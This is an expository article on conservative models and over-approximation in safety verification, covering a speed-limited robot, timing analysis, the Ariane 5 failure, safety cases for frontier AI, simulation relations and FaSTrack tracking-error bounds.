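# Using crude conservative models to bound the behavior of complex AI systems

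## What a conservative model is

A conservative model of a system is a simplified description that includes everything the system can do and may also include things it cannot do. Engineers use such models to prove limits on systems too complicated to analyze in full, and in control engineering and software verification they have worked out exactly when this is valid. AI developers have begun to use similar arguments, with much less mathematical support, to claim that a particular AI system is too weak to cause serious harm.

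### A robot with a speed limit

Suppose a robot runs software that nobody understands. It starts from a mark on the floor of a flat hall, and the nearest wall is 8 meters away. Its motor cannot drive it faster than 2 meters per second. After 3 seconds the robot has covered at most 2 × 3 = 6 meters of ground, whatever turns it took on the way. It is therefore somewhere inside a disc of radius 6 meters around the mark, and it cannot have hit the wall. With $x(t)$ for the robot's position at time $t$ and $v(t)$ for its velocity, the whole proof is one line:

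$$\|x(t)-x(0)\| \;\le\; \int_0^t \|v(s)\|\,ds \;\le\; 2t.$$

The bound reaches 8 meters at $t = 4$, so the guarantee holds only for $t < 4$. If we account for the robot's width and it measures 30 centimeters from center to bumper, the disc's radius must grow by 30 centimeters, but the wall is still out of reach at 3 seconds. The proof doesn't depend on the software, so it still holds if the software is updated.

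The robot, with its software, gearbox and battery, is the *concrete system*: the real thing about which someone wants to make a safety claim. A *behavior* is one complete course that the system could take, here a path through the hall over the 3 seconds. A *safety property* is a claim that something bad happens in none of the behaviors, for instance that the robot never touches the wall. The *coarse model* is a point that may move in any direction, and change direction at will, so long as its speed never exceeds 2 meters per second. Such a point can slide sideways and reverse in an instant, which no ordinary wheeled robot can do. But every path open to the robot is also open to the point, and that makes the point an *over-approximation* of the robot: a coarse model that allows every behavior the concrete system can show, and usually more. In symbols, if

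$$B(\text{robot}) \subseteq B(\text{point}),$$

where $B$ stands for the set of possible behaviors, and if no path in $B(\text{point})$ reaches the wall, then no path in $B(\text{robot})$ reaches it either.

The same inclusion does the work in models with far more structure. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, take as their running example a small vehicle that must cross a rectangular area to a goal without coming too close to an obstacle. They cut its possible positions and headings into 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cells, and from then on they track only which cell the vehicle is in. For the cells to form a conservative model, every state of the vehicle must fall in some cell, and the list of cells that can follow a given cell must include every one into which the real dynamics could carry the vehicle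 in one step. (This is a case of a simulation relation, a matching of states under which the coarse model can copy every step of the concrete system.)

Inexperienced model-builders tend to break these conditions in four ways, according to Peper and colleagues, and the robot in the hall can illustrate each. The model may not cover every state. If the robot can start anywhere within 3 meters of the mark, for example, the disc needs a radius of 9 meters, and the wall falls inside it. The model may omit a movement that the system can make, such as driving in reverse. The builder may exclude a behavior that looks absurd, such as holding full throttle for three seconds, without proving that it cannot occur. Or the builder may translate the claim into the model incorrectly, for example by checking that the robot's center stays clear of the wall when the claim was about its bumper.

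### Soundness and vacuous bounds

A method is *sound* if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe, provided the method's assumptions hold. A sound method can still fail to prove that a safe system is safe. If the wall were at 5 meters, the disc would reach past it, so the coarse model could no longer prove the robot safe, even though the software might keep the robot within a meter of the mark. The failed proof would not be evidence of a collision. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017), which deals with systems that mix continuous motion and sudden switches, accepts over-approximation in safety analysis because the only error it can cause is to classify a safe system as unsafe. This happens when the enlarged set of states contains unsafe states that the system never reaches.

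Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A model in which the robot can be anywhere at any time is sound for every robot, but nobody can prove anything useful with it. The speed-limited point becomes more like that model as time passes. After a minute, its disc has a radius of 120 meters and probably covers the whole building. It is still true that the robot is within 120 meters of the mark, but this is a *vacuous bound*, meaning one too loose to support any useful claim.

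Programmers of systems with hard deadlines, such as engine controllers, face the same trade-off when they need an upper limit on how long a program can take to run. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, surveys methods for finding this limit. By the survey's standards, a tool's bounds must be safe, meaning never below the true worst case, and should be tight, meaning not far above it. Achieving both is hard because simplification discards information, which makes the bounds looser.

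The survey also explains that no method can produce such bounds for arbitrary programs, because it would then solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program ever stops. Timing analysis is possible because real-time programmers only write programs that always terminate, and they put explicit limits on loops and recursion. These restrictions play the same role as the top speed of the robot's motor. In both cases, one well-understood part of the system limits the rest, so the analyst can ignore most of the system.

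### Averages, tests and imagined worst cases

People use the word "conservative" loosely for several things that are not over-approximations. The first is a model that is accurate on average. Suppose a thousand logged runs show the robot 1.5 meters from the mark after 3 seconds, give or take 20 centimeters. This is a much better forecast than the 6-meter disc, but the disc covers the one run in which the robot drives at full speed toward the wall. The model based on the logs does not, and fitting the logs more closely would not fix that.

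Testing has a different defect. Suppose that the longest distance in those thousand runs was 3.1 meters. The true maximum, whatever it is, lies somewhere between the test result and the proven bound:

$$3.1 \;\le\; \text{true maximum} \;\le\; 6.$$

A set of tests samples the behaviors, so it *under-approximates* them. Everything in the sample can happen, but other things can happen too. For execution times, Wilhelm and colleagues note that measurement generally underestimates the worst case, and that most of industry still relied on it when they wrote. A common patch is to add a safety margin, such as 20 percent, to the longest time measured. The Hamburg University of Technology's *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* describes this practice as highly unsafe, since nothing guarantees that the chosen inputs include those that cause the worst case. For the robot, the margin would raise 3.1 meters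 to 3.7, a figure that isn't based on what the motor can do.

Tests do support other claims. If one run ends 5 meters from the mark, the robot can get 5 meters from the mark, which no disc could have proved. A thousand runs without a collision, drawn at random from the conditions of actual use, would also justify 95 percent confidence that the collision rate is below about 0.3 percent per run. This only bounds how often collisions happen, and it no longer applies when the conditions change or someone deliberately searches for a run that ends in a collision.

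The third substitute is the worst case that someone happened to think of. It can underestimate the true worst case, even though it looks safer than testing. Wilhelm and colleagues give an example from processor timing. Processors keep recently used instructions in a cache, a small fast memory, and lose time whenever the next instruction is missing from it. An analyst who does not know whether the instruction will be there might assume that it is missing and treat the resulting time as the worst case. On the Motorola ColdFire 5307, that time can be too short. When the instruction is present, the processor goes on to fetch further instructions along the branch it predicts the program will take. If the prediction is wrong, the processor has to undo the work, and the useless instructions have meanwhile pushed useful ones out of the cache. This can take longer than the original miss would have.

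So the worst choice at one step can lead to a better outcome overall. A sound analysis must therefore follow both possibilities whenever it can't rule one out. The same problem could arise with the robot. If it must cross the track of a closing gate, half speed may be more dangerous than full speed. The 6-meter disc avoids this problem because drawing it didn't require picking a scenario.

### Conservative for which claim

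Whether a model is conservative depends on the claim it is used to support, and a model that is conservative for one claim can be badly misleading about another. Suppose the robot must reach an exit 5 meters from the mark within 3 seconds. The exit lies inside the disc, so the speed limit does not rule the trip out, but the robot may stand still for the whole 3 seconds. The disc is therefore conservative for "it will not hit the wall" but useless for "it can reach the exit in time". To support the second claim, an engineer would need a model that includes only movements the robot is certain to be able to make, at a speed it is certain to attain.

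A single analysis may need both an over-approximation and an under-approximation, which makes it easy to confuse the two. To bound a program's running time from above, an analyst has to know which instructions are in the cache. Wilhelm and colleagues explain that the sound approach is to list only the instructions that are definitely there each time the program reaches a given point. Listing any others could make the estimated running time too low, so the analysis uses an under-approximation of the cache contents to produce an over-approximation of the running time.

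### When the assumption fails

If the floor slopes, the robot can roll faster than the 2 meters per second its motor can drive it. If the wheels turn freely and friction is negligible, a robot that starts from rest on a 15-degree incline covers about 11 meters in 3 seconds and hits the wall. The arithmetic behind the disc was correct, but it relied on the assumption that the robot could not move faster than its motor could drive it. That assumption holds on a flat floor, and nobody had thought to write it down.

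On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 37 seconds after engine ignition. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the computer that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, which stopped when it tried to convert a number too large for its new format. Engineers had examined such conversions and found seven variables at risk. To keep the computer's workload under a target of 80 percent, they protected four and left three unprotected, because they reasoned that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

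This is the same argument as in the robot example, that the quantity cannot get that big. But the unit's design came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4, and Ariane 5 flew a different early trajectory with much higher horizontal speeds. A backup unit running the same software failed too. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The Board also found no direct justification in the source code for leaving them unprotected, and it judged that the volume of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. It wanted every mission-critical device to carry a declaration of the operating limits that follow from its design, which for the robot would be a restriction to flat floors.

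### Safety cases

In several industries, such declarations go in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which it is valid. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

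Safety cases have long used conservative estimates. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the British nuclear industry, gives the example of an analyst who deliberately assumes a radiation dose above the best estimate. It also warns that over-conservatism is relatively common and makes safety cases larger, more complex and more expensive than necessary.

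AI developers have reason to want a bound of this kind because nobody can work out from a large neural network's parameters everything it might do, and tests only sample its behavior. Feakins and colleagues complain that current safety cases for AI present a system as safe because its developer cannot find problems with it at deployment, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. A limit that held regardless of what went on inside the network would be a much better foundation. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues attempt something similar with an inability argument, which claims that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Developers admit that this standard is still far off. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged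 the difficulty of making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

A crude model is harder to justify for an AI system than for a robot, partly because a motor's top speed is easy to measure and no one has an equally simple figure for what an AI system can do. Any crude model of an AI system has to take its limit from somewhere else, and its user has to show that the system can't exceed that limit. In both cases, the user needs to know what must be true for the crude model's conclusion to apply to the real system.

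## Which claims carry over from a coarse model to the real system

A point that can move in any direction can clearly follow every path of a wheeled robot. It is harder to see whether a coarse model of a computer chip or an aircraft can reproduce every behavior of the real system, and there are usually far too many behaviors to compare one by one. Computer scientists instead compare single steps of the model and the system.

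### Comparing single steps

*Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) describes a program as a *transition system*, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of starting states $I \subseteq S$, and a set of allowed steps. The notation $s \to t$ means that the system can go from $s$ to $t$ in one step. A *run* is a sequence $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ that starts in $I$ and follows allowed steps. The coarse model is also a transition system, with its own states $\hat S$, starting states $\hat I$ and steps.

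A simulation relation is a set $R$ of pairs $(s, \hat s)$, each matching a concrete state with a coarse one. Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, gives a definition that amounts to three conditions:

1. Every concrete starting state has a related coarse starting state.
2. If $(s, \hat s)$ is in $R$ and $s \to t$, then the coarse model has a step $\hat s \to \hat t$ with $(t, \hat t)$ in $R$.
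3. Related states agree on the facts that the claim mentions, such as whether the robot is touching the wall.

Let $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ be any concrete run. By condition 1, the coarse model can start in some $\hat s_0$ related to $s_0$. Suppose a coarse run has reached $\hat s_k$, related to $s_k$. When the concrete system steps to $s_{k+1}$, the coarse model can step to some $\hat s_{k+1}$ related to $s_{k+1}$, by condition 2. By induction, every concrete run has a coarse counterpart that is related to it at every step. If $s_k$ is a bad state, then $\hat s_k$ is bad too, by condition 3. So if no coarse run reaches a bad state, no concrete run does.

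The engineer only has to check pairs of states and single steps, but the conclusion covers runs of any length. Milner published an early version of this technique in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971). According to *where simulation came from* (2025), a history of the idea, Milner noticed that programmers often store data in an awkward but efficient form while thinking about it in a more natural one. He wanted to show that the real program "simulates" the ideal program in the programmer's head. Grumberg and most others now use the word the other way around, so that the coarse model simulates the concrete system. They still draw conclusions about the real system from the simpler one, as Milner did.

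The easiest way to get a coarse model that meets the conditions is to merge states into groups, such as the 1,000 cells that Peper and colleagues use for their vehicle. The model can step from one group to another whenever some state in the first can step to some state in the second. Clarke and colleagues point out that this is the most accurate coarse model possible for a given grouping. Adding extra steps makes the model less accurate but never unsound, so they could derive a looser model directly from a program's text without constructing the full system. They used this method to verify an arithmetic circuit with more than $10^{1300}$ reachable states.

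### Claims that do not carry over

Merging has a price, which a system with four states is enough to show. The system starts in $s_0$ and moves to $s_1$, where it stays forever. There is also a state $s_2$, from which it would move to a goal $g$ and stay there, but nothing leads to $s_2$. Now merge $s_1$ and $s_2$ into a single coarse state $B$, and write $A$ and $G$ for the coarse versions of $s_0$ and $g$:

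$$\text{concrete: } s_0 \to s_1, \quad s_2 \to g \qquad\qquad \text{coarse: } A \to B \to G$$

The coarse model can also stay in $B$, because $s_1$ can. All three conditions hold, so this is a valid simulation relation. But the coarse model has a run to the goal and the concrete system has none. The coarse run enters $B$ by a step that leads to $s_1$ and leaves it by a step that only $s_2$ can take.

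If $g$ is a place the robot should reach, an engineer who trusts the coarse model will plan a trip the robot cannot make. If $g$ is a hazard, the error is only a false alarm. Engineers call this a spurious counterexample and can often remove it by splitting $B$ again.

The table compares four claims about this system. A claim carries over if, for every coarse model and concrete system linked by a simulation relation, its truth in the model guarantees its truth in the system.

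| Claim | In the coarse model | In the concrete system | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run reaches the goal | false | true | yes |
| Every run eventually reaches the goal | false | false | yes, if every state has a next step |
| Some run reaches the goal | true | false | no |
| From every reachable state, some run leads to the goal | true | false | no |

Grumberg states the general rule. Claims about all runs, called *universal* claims, carry over from the coarse model to the concrete system. Claims that some run exists, called *existential* claims, carry over only from the concrete system to the coarse model. The last claim in the table combines both kinds and carries over in neither direction.

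Grumberg requires every state to have at least one next step. Without this requirement, $s_1$ could be a dead end. The only step out of $B$ would then lead to $G$, so every coarse run would reach the goal even while the concrete system was stuck in $s_1$. A system that can halt meets the requirement if the model includes a step from the halted state to itself.

A universal claim that carries over to the real system may still be only trivially true. For example, "every request is eventually granted" holds in a system that never receives a request. Grumberg recommends a "sanity check" that a request can occur. That claim is existential, so a coarse model with extra behaviors cannot confirm it. Someone has to check it on the concrete system, where a single test run in which a request occurs is enough.

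An engineer who wants to prove on a coarse model that something can happen needs the opposite relation, in which every coarse step has a concrete counterpart from every related state. The merged model doesn't satisfy this, because $B$ can step to $G$ but $s_1$ cannot step to $g$. A relation that works in both directions is a *bisimulation*, and both kinds of claim then hold in the coarse model exactly when they hold in the real system. However, the coarse model can no longer merge states whose futures differ in any way that could affect the claims, so it usually can't be nearly as small.

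### When someone chooses the inputs

In a control problem, a controller chooses an input at each step, such as a robot's steering angle, and then wind or wheel slip determines which of several outcomes follows. The engineer wants to know whether some way of choosing inputs keeps the robot safe whichever outcomes occur, a claim that is existential about the inputs and universal about the outcomes.

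Plain simulation treats an input and its outcome as one step, so it cannot support a claim of this kind. Suppose the step from $s_2$ to $g$ requires an input called "forward", which isn't available in $s_1$. A controller with the rule "in $B$, go forward" reaches the goal in the coarse model, but in the concrete system the robot arrives in $s_1$ and cannot apply the rule. A coarse model for control may therefore exaggerate what the wind can do, since extra outcomes only make the engineer more cautious, but it must not include inputs the controller lacks, since the plan might rely on them.

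*Alternating simulation* builds this into the definition. Write $F(x,u)$ for the set of states that can follow state $x$ under input $u$, and $\hat F$ for the same thing in the coarse model. A relation $R$ is an alternating simulation relation if

$$\forall (x,\hat x)\in R \;\; \forall \hat u \;\; \exists u \;\; \forall x' \in F(x,u) \;\; \exists \hat x' \in \hat F(\hat x,\hat u): \quad (x',\hat x') \in R,$$

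where $\hat u$ ranges over the inputs available in $\hat x$, and $u$ over those available in $x$. The formula reads from left to right like the rules of a game. For any input that the coarse controller might choose, there must be a real input to answer it. Whatever outcome then follows in the real system, the coarse model must allow a matching one. The merged model breaks these rules, since no real input in $s_1$ answers "forward". The same picture guides the design of controllers: *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) treats the coarse model as the board of a two-player game between a controller and an adversary.

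If an alternating simulation relation exists and the real and coarse systems start in related states, every controller for the coarse model has a counterpart for the real system. The proof is the same induction as before, except that each step also translates the control input. The coarse controller picks $\hat u$, the relation guarantees a suitable $u$, the real system moves to some $x'$, and the relation guarantees a coarse state $\hat x'$ related to $x'$. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) extends the idea to systems that behave partly at random and whose dynamics are not fully known. Other versions allow the two systems to differ by up to a fixed numerical error.

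### Running a coarse controller on a real machine

The existence of a real controller does not mean that it is practical to build. Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless concretization relation*, describe what it has to contain. One part is an *interface*, a rule that takes the real state, the coarse state and the coarse input and returns a real input. The controller must also keep track of the coarse state. After each step it looks for a coarse state that matches the new real state and that the coarse model allows as a successor:

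$$\hat x' \in \hat F(\hat x,\hat u) \cap R(x'),$$

where $R(x')$ is the set of coarse states related to $x'$. To do this, the controller has to remember its last coarse state and input and consult the coarse model while the machine is running. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, note that such a model can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

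A controller that drops the memory and chooses its input from the real state alone can steer the system into an obstacle, as an example from Calbert and colleagues shows. The system starts in state 1 and must reach the target, state 5, without entering the obstacle, state 3. The coarse states are cells that can overlap, and real state 2 lies in two of them, $b$ and $c$. The coarse plan starts in cell $a$, which contains state 1, passes through $b$ and ends at the target, using the coarse input $\alpha$ twice. In $b$, $\alpha$ corresponds to the real input 0, which takes state 2 to the target. In $c$, $\alpha$ corresponds to the real input 1, which takes state 2 to the obstacle, and a controller without memory may choose this input because it can't tell which of the two cells the plan is in.

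A controller with memory keeps track of the plan having reached $b$, so it applies 0. A controller without memory has only the current state, 2, which lies in both cells, so it may apply either input. The run 1, 2, 3 is then possible, even though the coarse plan was correct and an alternating simulation relation holds.

The remedy in that paper is a stricter relation, the *memoryless concretization relation*. Alternating simulation requires the coarse model to allow at least one of the cells that contain the new real state, while the stricter relation requires it to allow all of them, so it no longer matters which one the controller picks. In the example, this adds a step from $a$ to $c$. The plan through $b$ could now end up in $c$ and then hit the obstacle, so it no longer counts as a solution. The only remaining plan goes through another cell, $e$.

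The extra steps make the coarse model more pessimistic. Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024) measure this effect in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, using a system that has to cross a row of five cells, two of which overlap. The best guarantee is 3 steps under alternating simulation and 4 under the memoryless relation. In a two-dimensional illustration with round, overlapping cells, one coarse input has 4 possible successor cells under alternating simulation and 15 under the memoryless relation. If no state lies in more than one cell, the two relations coincide, so the controller can do without memory and keep the same guarantee.

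A memoryless controller still needs the exact real state, which many sensors can't measure. Reissig and colleagues illustrate this with a cell that contains two states. One requires input 0 to leave the cell and the other requires input 1, and the wrong input can keep the system where it is. An alternating simulation relation holds, because each state has an input that works. But a controller that receives only the cell can't determine which input to apply.

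Their *feedback refinement relation* rules this out by requiring the real input to be the same as the coarse one. For every related pair $(x,\hat x)$, each input $u$ available in $\hat x$ must also be available in $x$ and must satisfy

$$R(F(x,u)) \subseteq \hat F(\hat x,u).$$

The coarse model must allow a transition to every cell containing a state that the real system could reach under $u$. The engineer can then connect the coarse controller to the real system through a quantizer, a device that identifies which cell the state is in. However, the controller has to treat all states in a cell alike. If nearby states tend to move apart under the system's dynamics, a single input can send the states in one cell to many different cells. Calbert, Girard and Jungers warn that the control problem on the coarse model may then have no solution.

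| Relation | Real input | Cells the coarse model must allow next | What the controller needs while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating simulation | may differ from the coarse input | at least one that contains the new state | exact state, memory, the coarse model |
| Memoryless concretization | may differ from the coarse input | all that contain the new state | exact state |
| Feedback refinement | same as the coarse input | all that contain the new state | current cell |

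Reissig and colleagues proved that a feedback refinement relation is necessary as well as sufficient for every possible coarse controller to work on the real system through a quantizer alone. Calbert and colleagues extended this two-way result to alternating simulation, the memoryless relation and two others, each with its own type of interface. An individual controller may still work without the relation. In the obstacle example, the plan through $e$ succeeds without memory on the original coarse model, but an engineer would have to verify that plan separately.

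### Conditions for a transfer argument

An argument that moves a claim from a coarse model to a concrete system needs four things.

1. **The coarse model includes every starting state.** The proof says nothing about a run from a missing starting state.

2. **The coarse model includes every step.** One missing step is enough to break the guarantee for every run that takes it, from that point on.

3. **The claim refers only to what the coarse model keeps.** In one of Grumberg's examples, the model records only whether a number is even or odd. It might prove that the number is always even, but nobody can use it to prove that the number stays below 100. When cells straddle a boundary, the translation has to err on the safe side: a cell counts as an obstacle if any part of it touches the obstacle, but as a target only if all of it lies inside the target. Calbert, Girard and Jungers capture this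 in the requirement that any real run matching an acceptable coarse run must itself be acceptable. The condition for targets in *Memoryless concretization relation* is too weak here, because it accepts a cell that merely overlaps the target, and the system could stop in the part outside. Nor does the relation protect against mistakes in writing the claim down. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which generates controllers from requirements in ordinary language, can use a feedback refinement relation to carry a formal requirement over to the real system. If the formal version misstates what the user meant, the misstatement carries over too.

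4. **Each input is on the right side of the quantifier.** Inputs that the designer controls belong under "there exists", and the coarse model must not offer any that the real system lacks. Inputs that anyone else controls belong under "for every", together with the wind, and the coarse model must not leave any out. For a claim that an AI system cannot help with some harmful task, the prompts belong under "for every", because the person writing them may be trying to make the claim false.

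## Tracking-error bounds in robot control

If a coarse model leaves out some of the real system's movements, a safety proof about the model does not carry over to the system. Robots still routinely plan routes with such models. A drone in an unfamiliar building has to replan within a fraction of a second whenever its sensors detect a new obstacle, and a search that accounted for tilt, thrust and momentum would take too long. The planning software therefore treats the drone as a point that moves at whatever velocity the plan requires. This model leaves out the real drone's drift in the wind and its overshoot at corners.

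The *planning model* represents the vehicle as a moving point. The *tracking model* describes in more detail how the vehicle responds to its controls and to the wind, and engineers use it to design a controller that steers the vehicle after the point. The vehicle never follows the point exactly, but if an engineer can prove that it always stays within 12 centimeters of the point, then any route that keeps the point more than 12 centimeters from every obstacle is also safe for the vehicle. This guaranteed limit is called a *tracking-error bound*.

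### A bound worked out by hand

Consider a vehicle on a straight track. The planned position $z$ moves at a velocity $v$ that the planner chooses, up to a maximum $v_{\max}$ in either direction. The vehicle's position is $x$, and the two change according to

$$z' = v, \qquad x' = -k(x-z) + d.$$

The term $-k(x-z)$ is the controller. It drives the vehicle back toward the planned position at a speed proportional to the gap, and the constant $k$ sets how hard it drives. The disturbance $d$ stands for the wind, which can push the vehicle at up to $d_{\max}$ either way. This assumed limit is the *disturbance bound*. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives an equation for the tracking error $e = x - z$:

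$$e' = -ke + d - v.$$

Suppose the error has grown to exactly $(v_{\max}+d_{\max})/k$. The controller's term is then $-(v_{\max}+d_{\max})$, while $d - v$ is at most $d_{\max}+v_{\max}$. The sum cannot be positive, so the gap cannot widen any further. The same reasoning applies when the vehicle is behind the planned position, and therefore

$$|e(0)| \le \frac{v_{\max}+d_{\max}}{k} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |e(t)| \le \frac{v_{\max}+d_{\max}}{k} \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0.$$

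With $k = 5$ per second, $v_{\max} = 0.5$ m/s and $d_{\max} = 0.1$ m/s, the bound is (0.5 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.12 m. No smaller bound would hold for this controller, because the gap approaches 0.12 m if the planned point sets off at full speed with the wind against the vehicle.

The over-approximation of this vehicle is the plan enlarged by the error bound, meaning every movement that stays within 0.12 m of the planned position at each moment. The vehicle's path is one of those movements, whatever the wind does. The planning model alone is not an over-approximation, because the planned point never exceeds 0.5 m/s and the vehicle can briefly reach almost 0.7 m/s. When the vehicle has fallen nearly 0.12 m behind, the controller drives it forward at about 0.6 m/s, and the wind can then turn and add another 0.1 m/s.

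So the engineer enlarges each obstacle and shrinks each target by 0.12 m before planning. In terms of simulation relations, a real position matches a planned one if they are at most 0.12 m apart. Without the enlarged obstacles, the vehicle could touch a wall even though the matching planned position is clear of it.

The bound also depends on the controller, whereas the disc for the robot in the hall was valid for any software because the motor could not exceed 2 m/s. Setting $k = 0$ switches the controller off, so the error equation becomes $e' = d - v$ and the gap can grow by 0.6 m every second. The vehicle stays close to the simple model only because the controller keeps correcting it. The concrete system in this kind of proof is therefore the vehicle together with its controller, and an engineer who replaces the controller has to derive the bound again. The planner can be replaced with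 any other that respects the 0.5 m/s limit and the enlarged obstacles.

A controller can keep a vehicle close to its planned point only if the vehicle is fast enough. At a gap of 0.12 m, this controller commands a speed of 5 × 0.12 = 0.6 m/s. Suppose the vehicle's own speed cannot exceed 0.4 m/s. If the planned point moves away at 0.5 m/s and the wind pushes the vehicle back at 0.1 m/s, the vehicle advances at only 0.3 m/s, and the gap grows by 0.2 m each second, or 12 m each minute. The gap then has no finite bound, and a better controller would not help because the vehicle is already at top speed.

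The engineer can, however, slow down the planning model. If the planned point moves at no more than 0.3 m/s, the vehicle's top speed of 0.4 m/s is just enough to keep up with the point while countering the wind, and the bound is (0.3 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.08 m. Most coarse models have to describe a system as it is, but a planning model partly prescribes how the vehicle should move, so the engineer can choose motion that the vehicle can follow.

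### A pursuit game between two models

Few vehicles are simple enough for this sort of algebra. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017), short for "Fast and Safe Tracking", gave a general method for computing the bound and the controller that enforces it. A longer paper of the same name (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to more pairs of models and to bounds that grow over time.

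The running example is a car. Its tracking model has five variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. The controller sets how quickly the speed and turn rate change, and small disturbances act on the car's motion. The planning model has only the three variables for position and heading. It moves at a constant speed and, unlike the car, can change its turn rate instantly.

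The calculation begins by describing the car from the planning model's point of view. Placing the planning model at the origin and measuring everything else relative to it gives a *relative state* $r$, which changes according to

$$r' = g(r, u_s, u_p, d),$$

where $u_s$ is the car's input, $u_p$ is the planner's input and $d$ is the disturbance. For the car, $r$ consists of the relative position and heading plus the car's own speed and turn rate. That makes five numbers instead of the eight in the two models together. The car's location in the building has dropped out of the equation, so a single computation covers every route through every building, and an engineer can run it before anyone knows where the obstacles are.

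The next step is to treat the problem as a game in which the car is the pursuer and the planning model is the evader. The pursuer picks $u_s$ to keep the gap small, while the evader picks $u_p$ and the wind $d$ to make it large. A bound that holds for the most evasive plan also holds for every other plan, including those from real planners, which don't try to evade the car. The engineer therefore needs to know only the limits on the planning algorithm's inputs, not how the algorithm works. Herbert and colleagues list neural networks among the planners that could be used.

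Let $l(r)$ be the squared distance between the car and the planned position. The *value function* gives the largest squared distance that will ever occur, starting from $r$, if both sides play as well as they can:

$$V(r) = \sup_{\gamma_p,\,\gamma_d}\; \inf_{u_s(\cdot)}\; \sup_{t \ge 0}\; l(r(t)).$$

The strategies $\gamma_p$ and $\gamma_d$ determine the planner's input and the wind at each moment from the car's inputs up to that moment. $V(r)$ can be much larger than $l(r)$. For example, a car that is very close to the planned position but moving away from it fast has a small $l$ and a large $V$, because it will drift farther before it can turn back.

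A computer finds $V$ by solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a type of partial differential equation, on a grid of relative states. It first works out the worst gap over a short period and then lengthens the period. The solution eventually stops changing if the car can always keep up with the planning model, but keeps growing if the car can't, as with the vehicle capped at 0.4 m/s.

The bound comes from the *level sets* of $V$, meaning the sets of relative states where $V$ is at most some constant $c$. A car that starts in such a set and uses the best inputs never leaves it. To see why, let all sides play optimally from $r(0)$. Then $V(r(0))$ is the maximum of $l$ over the entire future. The future as seen from a later time $t$ is only part of that future, and the maximum over a part cannot exceed the maximum over the whole:

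$$V(r(0)) = \sup_{s \ge 0} l(r(s)) \;\ge\; \sup_{s \ge t} l(r(s)) = V(r(t)).$$

So $V$ never increases, and a car that starts with $V \le c$ keeps $V \le c$. Planner motion or wind milder than the worst case only makes the car's task easier. Since $l$ never exceeds $V$, the squared distance also stays at or below $c$. The minimum of $V$ gives the tightest bound. For the car, this minimum is about 0.004, and Chen and colleagues report a distance bound of about 0.065.

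The proof assumes that the car uses the best inputs, and the value function supplies those as well. The gradient $\nabla V$ shows which changes in the relative state would make the worst future gap larger, and the safety controller picks the input that does most to prevent them:

$$u_s^*(r) = \arg\min_{u_s}\, \max_{u_p,\,d}\; \nabla V(r)\cdot g(r,u_s,u_p,d).$$

The vehicle can look this input up in a stored table. Well inside the level set, it can use any controller, such as one that saves fuel. At the edge, it must switch to the safety controller to keep the guarantee. The edge depends on all five variables, so the vehicle can't detect it from the distance to the planned position alone. A car close to that position may already be at the edge if it is going too fast.

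While the vehicle is moving, its software enlarges each detected obstacle by the error bound, shrinks the goal, and has the planner find a route for the simple model. This works only if the sensors reach far enough. If the planned point can stop instantly, the required range is the error bound plus the farthest the point can travel in one planning step.

The computed bound is slightly weaker than the one in the theorem, which assumes an exact $V$ and a controller that reacts continuously. The software reads $V$ from a grid and updates the controls at intervals, 15 times a second in the car simulation. Both papers add a small margin to the level that defines the bound because $V$ is a numerical solution, but they describe the margin only as "suitably small". They refer to other work for the effect of the intervals.

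### Simulated cars and quadrotors

Chen and colleagues tested the method in three simulations, each with obstacles that the vehicle discovered along the way.

| Vehicle and planning model | Bound | Observed error | Computation in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with 5 variables, plan with 3 | 0.065 | below 0.05 while the safety controller acted | about 23 hours |
| Quadrotor with 10 variables, plan with 3 | reported as 0.9 m | below the bound in worst-case wind | about 12 hours |
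| Quadrotor with 8 variables, plan with 4 | at least 1.11 m, growing over time | below 0.45 m | about 30 hours |

The car's error stayed well under its bound because the simulated disturbances were random within their limits and the planner was heading for a goal, rather than both acting to maximize the error. Once the table was computed, each step took about 66 milliseconds for planning and about 2 for finding the car's next input. The 23 hours were spent computing the table on a grid of roughly 55 million points. A sixth variable with 40 grid points would multiply that number by 40, and Chen and colleagues consider five variables the limit of what the method can handle directly.

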